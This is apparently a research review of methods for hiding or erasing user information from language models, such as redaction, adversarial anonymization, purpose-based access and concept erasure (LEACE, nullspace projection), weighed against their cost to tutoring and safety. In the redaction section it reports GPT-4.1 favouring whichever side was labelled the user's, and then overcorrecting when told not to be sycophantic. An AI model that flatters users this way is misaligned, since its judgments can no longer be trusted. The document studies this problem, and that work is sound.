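| Answer only a redacted version shown later in the same conversation | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the model further from the answer it gave without the user information. The instructions did reduce its average bias for or against particular groups, but the model seems to have been compensating for the information rather than ignoring it.

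Sending a redacted version of the case to a fresh copy of the model brought the original model's answers much closer to the blind ones than any instruction did, because the original mostly adopted the copy's verdict. However, when this step was optional, GPT-4.1 used it in at most 35% of cases, and it sometimes left "he" or "she" in the redacted text. A developer would do better to redact the text before the main model sees it.

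The same approach reduced sycophancy. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over cleaning, and labeled one side as the user's. GPT-4.1 strongly favored that side. When told not to be sycophantic, it favored the other side instead. Most of the bias disappeared when the model could see the verdict of a copy of itself that had been given only random letters for the parties. Some bias remained because the model overruled the copy more often when the verdict went against the user.

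The result casts doubt on experiments that try to blind a model by telling it to keep its information generic. However, GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

### Removing only what is irrelevant

Redaction can be limited to identity details that are irrelevant to the question. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used one model to find each mention of identity in a question and a second to judge whether removing it would change the information needed for an answer. Another model then rewrote the question without the irrelevant mentions. For example, if someone says they are in high school and asks about the sign of the covenant for Jewish males, the rewritten question should drop the mention of high school and keep "Jewish".

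On a test of factual accuracy, rewriting prompts to remove the user's identity reduced the differences between 18 kinds of user by 77%, compared with 11% for instructing the model not to use identity. On a test of refusing harmful requests, the instruction made the differences larger. The rewriting didn't reduce accuracy. Llama 3.3 answered 80.5% of the factual questions correctly with rewritten prompts and 80.3% when prompts mentioned no identity.

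Zhang and colleagues also tested a way to adapt reading level without changing the content. The model wrote its answer without information about the reader, a later step adjusted the style for a high school student or someone with a PhD, and a final check discarded any version whose meaning had changed. The two versions clearly differed in difficulty, but the answers were about equally good. This method might suit a developer who wants a model to explain things clearly without choosing its arguments to fit the reader, since matching people's style had no clear persuasive effect in the stock-picking experiment.

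The method handles only identities that users state outright. It would remove "I'm a retired nurse" but not the vocabulary that gives her away.

### Adversarial anonymization

Hiding a trait that a person's text implies but never states requires rewriting the text. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who wrote that they had walked over to see the "left shark thing" live after their final exams. The comment contains no place name for a redaction tool to remove, but a language model can work out that the writer lived in Glendale, Arizona, where a dancer in a shark costume became famous at the 2015 Super Bowl.

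Adversarial anonymization uses a model's ability to infer personal details from text to find and remove the clues that reveal them. For example, a nurse might reveal their approximate age and job by writing, "I qualified the year Nixon resigned, and this tax would fall hardest on the poor families on my ward."

1. One model, the adversary, guesses her attributes and explains its evidence. It guesses that she is in her seventies, because of Nixon, and works in a hospital, because of the ward.
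2. Another model, the anonymizer, rewrites the text to remove that evidence: "I've worked with poor families for decades, and this tax would fall hardest on them."
3. The adversary sees only the new text and guesses again. "Decades" still suggests an older person.
4. The anonymizer rewrites once more: "This tax would fall hardest on poor families."
5. The loop stops when the adversary can't infer anything, or after a fixed number of rounds.

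For 426 real Reddit profiles, GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of the attributes from the original text, 66.3% after redaction with a commercial tool and 41.6% after five rounds of the loop. People also rated the loop higher than redaction for preserving meaning, with average scores of 0.73 and 0.47 out of 1.

In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained a small model to perform both roles, so the text never has to leave the user's device. They tested it on synthetic comments, of which the "hard" ones reveal more through context. They used a stronger model, GLM-5, to do the guessing and to judge how much meaning survived.

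| Method | Attributes guessed correctly | Meaning kept | Guessed correctly, hard comments | Meaning kept, hard comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 62% | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| Redaction tool | 61% | 94% | 73% | 90% |
| Paraphrase | 54% | 85% | 71% | 89% |
| Loop with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 76% | 45% | 68% |
| GRASP, best balance | 26% | 61% | 38% | 48% |
| GRASP, most private | 20% | 42% | 33% | 36% |

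Redaction barely helps hide user attributes. The loop helps a lot, but at its most private setting, GRASP loses more than half of the text's meaning. The headline utility score for that setting is higher, at 0.68, because it also counts readability. The loop is much better at hiding some attributes than others. With Claude, correct guesses fell from 47% to 9% for location but only from 56% to 49% for income.

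When Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh penalized their anonymizer only for correct guesses by the adversary it trained against, it learned to disguise clues about the user well enough to mislead that adversary, but a stronger one could still interpret them. To prevent this, they had to penalize the anonymizer for every confident guess the adversary made, right or wrong.

Rewriting can also add sensitive details that the original question didn't imply. *Need to Know* (2026) found this in 7.2% of rewrites, one of which added a pet Chihuahua. Rewriting is also less successful outside a full loop. In *Beyond PII* (2025), a single rewrite by ChatGPT blocked the inference in only half of texts.

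### The reasons get through

The loop removes the nurse's age and job from her message but leaves her objection, so an AI arguing for the tax can answer it just as well as before.

This is the main limit of withholding information, and better anonymizers won't fix it. Researchers score anonymizers on how much meaning they preserve, and the meaning of a person's argument is their reasons. Rewriting the text heavily enough to obscure the nurse's objection would also obscure the child's arithmetic mistake.

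None of the experiments covered here measures how persuasive a model is when it receives only anonymized messages. Anonymizing messages would probably reduce persuasion only slightly, because supplying personal information added so little in the large UK experiments. Researchers could easily test this by putting an anonymizer between participants and a persuasive chatbot in a random half of conversations, and they could do the same with an AI tutor.

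### When the hidden fact matters

*LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,936 questions, such as requests for a workout routine, a mobile carrier or nacho toppings, where the answer should depend on the user's age, location or religion. Four models produced an answer that suited the user 43% to 47% of the time when given only the question, and about 95% of the time when also given the relevant fact about the user.

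That's a large loss, though the questions were chosen because the fact matters to them. Giving the models memory of past conversations doesn't necessarily prevent it. When they received the user's side of 50 past conversations, at least one of which revealed the fact indirectly, they still succeeded only 49% to 57% of the time. Users benefit far more from stating the fact outright, as in "I'm 70", than from relying on the model to infer it.

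Redaction can also make answers to everyday requests worse. In a small test with small models, *LLM-Redactor* (2026) found that a judge model preferred answers to the original prompts over answers to redacted ones 75% to 80% of the time.

The more serious harm is to safety. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) gives the example of "How long can a person go without eating?", which is a harmless question from most people but not from someone with an eating disorder. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had leading models answer health and money questions without any information about the user. An AI judge rated the answers 5 out of 7 for safety when it also had no information about the user, but rated the same answers 3 when it was told that the user was highly vulnerable, for example through a combination of debt, illness and isolation. Adding up to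 five facts about the user to the question didn't close the gap, so missing information is only part of the problem.

Children are a special case because many protections depend on knowing that the user is a child. *CASTLE* (Jia, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on risky situations involving students aged 7 to 22. Without a student profile, every model's average score was below 2.5 out of 5, and profiles made answers safer. The comparison favors profiles somewhat, since a third of the score is for matching the student's attributes. But a model can't be more careful with a nine-year-old than with an adult if it can't tell them apart. A developer might address this by having a separate system store the child's age and apply stricter rules, without giving the model any other information about her.

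*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes how personal context can lead a model to treat a harmful request as legitimate because the request seems to fit the user's life.

Disabled users face a similar trade-off. Someone who uses a screen reader may have to ask for image descriptions in every session if memory is off, but if it is on, that information may appear where they never wanted it. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) analyzes this using contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting where the person shared it. By that standard, an assistant should use the information to format its answers but keep it out of a job application, which isn't possible if users can only turn memory on or off.

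### Access limited by purpose

A developer could instead give the model user information for some tasks and withhold it for others. Databases have long done this with purpose-based access control, which *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) describes as checking the purpose of each request against the purpose for which the data was collected. For example, a record that a child adds the denominators when adding fractions would be labeled "teaching". A tutoring app could read it, but a political or sales app could not.

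The check on which user information is appropriate to reveal has to happen outside the model. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites a benchmark, CIMemories, in which frontier models had all of a user's stored information and had to decide what to reveal for each task. They got it wrong for up to 69% of attributes.

The hard part is recognizing the purpose. The easiest way is to have each app declare its purpose when it registers with the model's provider. This works for a tutoring company or an openly political campaign, but another campaign could hide its purpose by registering as an educational charity. General assistants such as ChatGPT have no single purpose, so a classifier would have to judge each conversation, including mixed cases like the student's essay on the sugar tax.

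Conversations also change topic. If a fractions lesson turns into an argument about school funding, the learner record is already in the model's context, and telling the model to ignore it probably won't work. The system would have to start a new context without the record, and that context wouldn't include the lesson either.

When the classifier's confidence is low, it should usually refuse access to the learner record. A tutor without the record can recover most of what it needs in a minute by asking the child to try a sum, but nobody can take the record back from a persuader. Still, a learner record probably wouldn't help a campaign much. Limiting access by purpose is a good privacy rule, but it wouldn't reduce persuasion much more than withholding a profile does.

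### Rules on targeting

The European Union already limits political targeting by purpose. Its regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission. A campaign may use personal data to target online advertisements only if it collected the data from the person concerned and that person gave explicit and separate consent for that use, according to EUbusiness. It may not profile people using special categories of data, such as ethnic origin or political opinions. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, targeting often relies on inferred data as well as data that people provide.

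Under these rules, a campaign in the EU couldn't target the nurse using a profile it had bought, least of all one that included her party. It's much less clear whether the rules would stop a chatbot from answering her objection, because they cover advertisements, including a party's in-house ones, and a reply to something she has just written may not count as targeting. Views expressed in a personal capacity also fall outside the regulation, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*.

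Article 5 of the EU's AI Act isn't limited to politics. It prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this materially distorts the person's behavior and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Systems can still use information about these vulnerabilities without exploiting them, so an AI tutor can take a child's age into account. But talking someone into supporting a sugar tax would rarely count as significant harm.

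AI developers also set their own rules, which they revise often. In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, its guidelines for model behavior, allowed general political persuasion but not content tailored to manipulate the views of specific individuals or demographic groups. Anthropic's usage policy that year also prohibited voter targeting. OpenAI's usage policies banned political campaigning altogether. If most of a model's persuasiveness doesn't depend on tailoring, this broader ban matters more, because a campaign could comply with a ban on tailoring and remain almost as persuasive.

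## Tests of removing user information from inside a model

Anonymizing a message leaves the user's reasons in it. A developer can instead let the model read the whole message and change how it represents or uses the information in it. In principle this could be more selective, since a model might answer the retired nurse's worry about poor families without estimating her age or income. Researchers built most of these methods to stop models from discriminating, so the evidence is mainly about gender and race.

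### Adversarial training

The oldest of these methods trains two networks against each other. An encoder turns a text into a list of numbers, h, and a classifier uses h for some task, such as deciding whether a tweet is positive. Meanwhile an adversary tries to guess a fact about the author, z, from the same numbers. If y is the right answer to the task and L measures error, the two sides have these goals:

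- the adversary minimizes L(adv(h), z)
- the encoder and classifier minimize L(c(h), y) − L(adv(h), z)

Because of the minus sign, the encoder is trained to make the adversary's predictions worse. If two groups are equally common and the adversary's accuracy falls to 50%, the information seems to be gone.

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested whether adversarial training had removed demographic information by freezing the trained encoder and training a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, on its output. The main tasks were predicting a tweet's sentiment and whether it mentioned another user.

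| Attribute and task | Fresh classifier's accuracy after ordinary training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Race, sentiment task | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Race, mention task | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Gender, mention task | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Age, mention task | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary's accuracy ended near 50% in every case, but the fresh classifier still beat chance. It recovered race even more accurately from tweets the encoder had never seen, with 59.7% accuracy on the sentiment task. The encoder had learned to hide race only from the adversary it was trained against, much like the anonymizer that disguised clues from its own adversary but not from a stronger one.

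### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed a method that works on a network after training. It uses linear classifiers, like the probes that read a chatbot's estimates of its user:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the activations x. Its weights, w, point in the direction that best separates the groups.
2. Remove the part of every x that lies along w, by computing x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w. Now w·x′ is zero for everyone, so this classifier is useless.
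3. Train another classifier on what is left, and repeat until none does better than guessing.

The name comes from the nullspace of w, which is the set of vectors whose product with w is zero.

Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of removal to word vectors, the lists of numbers that older language systems used to represent words. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%. But a small neural network, which can combine the numbers in nonlinear ways, was still 85.0% accurate.

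Each round of projection also deletes a dimension that may contain other useful information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection, removing the difference between the groups' averages, blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds and changed the remaining information less.

### Least-squares concept erasure

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out the smallest edit that blocks every linear classifier at once. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces each activation vector x with

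r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- μ is the average activation vector across all users.
- W is the whitening transformation, which rescales and mixes the activations so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. It is the inverse square root of their covariance matrix.
- P is a projection that keeps only the whitened directions that correlate with the attribute. If Σ lists the covariance of each activation with the attribute, P projects onto the space spanned by WΣ.
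- W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, which undoes the whitening.

W⁺PW(x − μ) is therefore the part of x that is linearly associated with the attribute, and LEACE subtracts it.

Suppose a model stores two numbers about each user. The number x₁ is 1 for users who write formally and −1 for the rest. The number x₂ is x₁ + z, where z is 1 for users over 60 and −1 for younger ones. The four combinations of writing style and age group are equally common, so μ is (0, 0). The variances of x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 2, and their covariance is 1. Only x₂ correlates with age, so Σ is (0, 1). LEACE subtracts W⁺PW(x − μ), which here equals (0, x₂ − x₁).

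| User | Before | After LEACE | After setting x₂ to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, formal | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Younger, formal | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Older, informal | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| Younger, informal | (−1, −2) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |

Older and younger users now look the same, while formal and informal users still look different. Setting x₂ to zero would hide age just as well, but the average squared change would be 2 instead of 1. LEACE makes a smaller change because it uses x₁ to rebuild the part of x₂ unrelated to age.

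After LEACE, every group has the same average activation vector. Belrose and colleagues prove that this is true exactly when no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activations and makes the same prediction for everyone. The result covers all convex loss functions, including the usual one, cross-entropy.

LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose a model represents older users as (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and younger users as (1, −1) or (−1, 1), with each pair equally common within its group. Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for every older user and −1 for every younger one, and a neural network can easily learn an equivalent rule.

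Even a linear rule can beat chance here. Guessing "older" whenever x₁ + x₂ is above 1 is right for three of the four kinds of user. This is possible because the guarantee covers expected loss, not accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly notes that a linear score can still be informative for ranking when the groups' averages are equal.

Belrose and colleagues suspect that blocking every nonlinear classifier without damaging the activations is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. Researchers are still trying to build nonlinear erasers. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests one using newly trained classifiers, the same kind of test Elazar and Goldberg used.

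### Setting the user to neutral

LEACE needs activations with labels, which are hard to get for every word of a conversation. A simpler method finds one direction, u, that separates two groups, and moves everyone to the midpoint between them, b:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If older users average 8 along this direction and younger users average 4, every user's value becomes 6. Deleting the direction would make every value zero, which might never normally occur in the model.

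Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested removing race and gender information from inside models that screened job applicants. Adding realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, had produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points between groups in interview rates, even when the models were told not to discriminate. Shifting the models' activations to the midpoint along the directions that represent race and gender, at every word and layer, usually cut the gap to under 1 point and always to under 2.5. This also worked when a college affiliation was the only hint of race. Deleting those directions entirely badly impaired the Gemma-3 models.

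Steering a chatbot toward having no information about its user has worked less well. *Reading Between the Prompts* describes conversations in which users never stated their background but mentioned foods or hobbies stereotypically linked to a group. When the researchers added the weights of a probe's "no information" class to the model's activations, the answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. This may be because the steering pushes the model toward "no information" without removing its existing estimate. Steering toward a background that the user had stated worked well, but steering too strongly made the model just repeat the group's name.

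Yan and colleagues had more success with deletion. They removed the directions associated with indirect hints about users' race, gender or age, then counted how many of the recommended movies fitted the stereotype. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced stereotyped recommendations far more than an instruction to ignore demographics did. But the edits were often imprecise. Stereotyped recommendations for the targeted attribute fell significantly in seven of 18 settings across three models, and those for the other attribute stayed the same in only three of those seven. On Qwen3-8B, removing race reduced the share of movies that were race-stereotyped by 13 percentage points and the share that were age-stereotyped by 10.

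### Training for consistent answers

A developer can also leave the model's estimate of the user in place and train the model not to act on it. There is some reason to expect this to work, because Zhang and colleagues found that mentioning a user's identity changed a model's answers while its internal factual knowledge stayed stable.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in the race or gender they mentioned. They labeled each pair according to whether the difference should affect the answer. Their most successful method works as follows:

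1. The model writes several answers to each prompt in a pair, for example one about a female patient and one about a male patient.
2. A program swaps the gendered words in the answers about the man, so that they refer to a woman.
3. A reward model scores both sets of answers as replies to the prompt about the woman. The same comparison happens in the other direction.
4. Training rewards good answers and penalizes any gap between the average scores of the two sets.

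Scoring both sets under the same prompt matters because reward models are biased too. The reward model in this experiment gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt was about white or male people.

Ordinary training for helpfulness made the model treat groups more differently. All the consistency methods slowed this, but none prevented it. Some also made the model's conversation worse. One version added paragraphs of irrelevant comment about demographics, and another did well on yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests but inserted short demographic phrases in conversation. Demir and colleagues report that answers to questions where identity matters kept their quality when the training mix included such questions.

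This method seems well suited to preventing trait-based targeting. The developer could pair the nurse's message with the same message from a farmer and train the model to answer both alike. The method seems poorly suited to preventing responsive counterargument, because the developer would have to pair messages that raise different objections and train the model to give both the same answer, when a chatbot is normally expected to respond to what the user says.

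Checking whether a model answers different users consistently could also be difficult. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) reports that models often mentioned much the same people and places to different kinds of users but shifted the emphasis. A persuader could influence people a lot by shifting emphasis, and a test that looked only for contradictory facts would miss these shifts.

### Dialect, topic and other clues that remain

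An attribute is rarely independent of the other information in a text. Elazar and Goldberg's race labels came from an algorithm that used the author's location and the words in each tweet, so the labels largely reflected dialect. An encoder that hid these labels completely would probably also lose information about how people write, which a chatbot needs to understand them.

The topic of a conversation can also reveal a user's demographics. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, mentioning stereotypically Asian foods and hobbies raised the share of conversations in which a probe labeled the user Asian from 7.4% to 98.8% for one model. Removing the model's estimate of ethnicity would still leave the topic in the conversation, such as a request for advice about miso soup. Because the demographic hints in Yan and colleagues' dialogues were about particular topics, their edit may have removed some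 information about the topic along with the demographic estimate.

Erasure can also work on average but fail within a subgroup. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender might be undetectable across a whole dataset while a classifier could still recover it among nurses, so they trained some of their classifiers on one profession at a time. A developer who erased age across all conversations would similarly need to check whether the model could still distinguish older users from younger ones in conversations about taxes.

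### What the edits damage

Most studies check for damage with multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, or PIQA, which covers everyday physical common sense. Narrow edits targeting race or gender usually do little harm to scores on these tests, but cruder ones can lower them sharply. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) compares several edits meant to reduce gender bias, one of which lowered a model's PIQA score to almost 50%, the score expected from guessing.

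| What the edit targeted | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, Mistral Small 24B | MMLU | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Race and gender, Gemma-3 12B | MMLU | 73.2% | 69.5% |
| Gender bias, a few chosen neurons | PIQA | 77.8% | 77.3% |
| Gender bias, a cruder edit | PIQA | 77.8% | 50.5% |
| Gender, BERT (an older language model) | Predicting a person's profession | 79.3% | 77.3% |
| Parts of speech, LLaMA 7B | Language modeling loss, in bits per byte | 0.69 | 1.73 |

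Yan and colleagues found that MMLU scores stayed within 0.6 points of normal when they deleted a direction exactly, and fell by at most 2.8 points when they subtracted more than that.

The last row of the table shows what can happen when an edit removes something the model relies on, in this case grammatical information rather than information about users. Belrose and colleagues erased information about whether words were nouns, verbs and so on from every layer, and the model became much worse at predicting text. Deleting random directions instead left the loss at 0.69. A model can predict most sentences without information about the user's age, so removing age is probably more like removing gender. Removing the user's latest argument may be more like removing grammar, because the argument strongly affects what a sensible reply would contain.

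Erasing information such as gender from a model doesn't always make it fairer. In the BERT experiment, erasing gender cut the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognized their profession from 0.198 to 0.084, but the gap rose to 0.158 when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited activations. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) reports that one method of erasing gender widened a similar gap from 0.0 to 3.4 points on data from Stack Overflow but narrowed it from 13.8 to 9.6 points on data from a question-and-answer site about English.

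### Why knowledge is different from demographics

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found that models internally estimate a user's expertise, which is much more useful for a tutor to know than the user's race or income. The researchers averaged the activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for sentences from novices. Adding the resulting direction to a model's activations made its answers harder to read, and subtracting it made them easier.

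Erasing this direction would directly damage explanations. *ExPerT* (2026) describes a system that estimates users' expertise from their questions and typing patterns. For novices, the system reorganizes an explanation into layers that assume no background, rather than just using shorter words. A model that couldn't tell novices from experts would have to give everyone the same version or ask each user which they wanted.

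Fuentes and Mueller found that stating a user's race, gender or income changed the model's estimate of the user's expertise, even when the question was the same. Income also affected how complex the answers were, while race and gender mostly didn't. Removing the influence of income could therefore make a model a better tutor, because it would no longer use income to estimate what a user knows.

But erasing a trait can also remove accurate information about what users know. LEACE gives the groups equal averages on every linear measure, including any linear measure of expertise. If a developer erases whether users are nurses, the average nurse will seem to know no more medicine than the average person, and the chatbot may start explaining triage to her. Differences among nurses can survive. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a variant called SPLINCE that preserves the relationship between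 the activations and a chosen label, so a developer could use it to protect the estimate of expertise.

Misconceptions are an even harder case. If an edit actually removed the model's distinction between children who add denominators and children who don't, the tutor couldn't match the lesson to the child. Age is also difficult because it is both a demographic attribute and a clue to what someone understands. Yan and colleagues warn that removing age information could eliminate suitable recommendations for children as well as stereotypes.

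### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured whether editing a model made it less persuasive or worse at teaching. A multiple-choice score can't substitute for either measurement, since a model can answer questions about fractions correctly and still fail to address a child's mistake.

Researchers could expand the sugar-tax and fractions test proposed earlier by erasing different kinds of information separately. They would randomly assign each person to one version of an open model and to either the sugar-tax conversation or a math lesson on something the person got wrong in a pretest.

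| Version of the model | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Unedited | Ordinary persuasion and teaching |
| Age, gender, income and personality erased | The contribution of traits |
| Opinions and objections erased | The contribution of the person's reasons |
| Knowledge and misconceptions erased | The contribution of the learner model |
| A random edit of the same size | Damage from editing in general |
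| Unedited, but showing replies written for someone else | The loss when replies ignore the person entirely |

Control groups would have an unrelated chat or lesson. Because a tax and a math problem differ in many ways, some participants should instead get a neutral lesson on how the tax works, followed by a factual test.

The main outcome for persuasion would be opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, measured right after the conversation and a month later. For teaching, it would be scores on a test taken without AI, right after the lesson and a week later. The researchers should also count fact-checkable claims, because an edit could make replies less persuasive merely by shortening them. To measure whether the model can still adapt an explanation, they could use the method from *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026), which is to request explanations at five levels of complexity and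 check whether jargon, information and length increase with each level.

The clearest evidence that persuasion can be separated from teaching would be a version of the model that lost at least half of its persuasive effect but no more than a quarter of its teaching effect, when the random edit had reduced both only slightly. The version without information about the user's opinions and objections is the most likely to show this result. If its teaching effect fell by as much as its persuasive effect, the model would probably be using much the same representation for an objection and a misconception.

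The teaching half of the test would need many more people than the persuasion half. Suppose the unedited model moves opinion by 9 points, and final ratings vary by about 16 points among people with similar starting views. Around 200 people per version of the model would then be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a loss of half the effect. If the lesson raises scores by 0.4 standard deviations, ruling out a loss of more than a quarter of that gain would take about 1,600 people per version, or fewer with a good pretest.

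Before recruiting participants, the researchers would need to train new nonlinear classifiers on the edited activations to see whether they could still recover the objections. If so, a model that stayed persuasive might still be using the objections.
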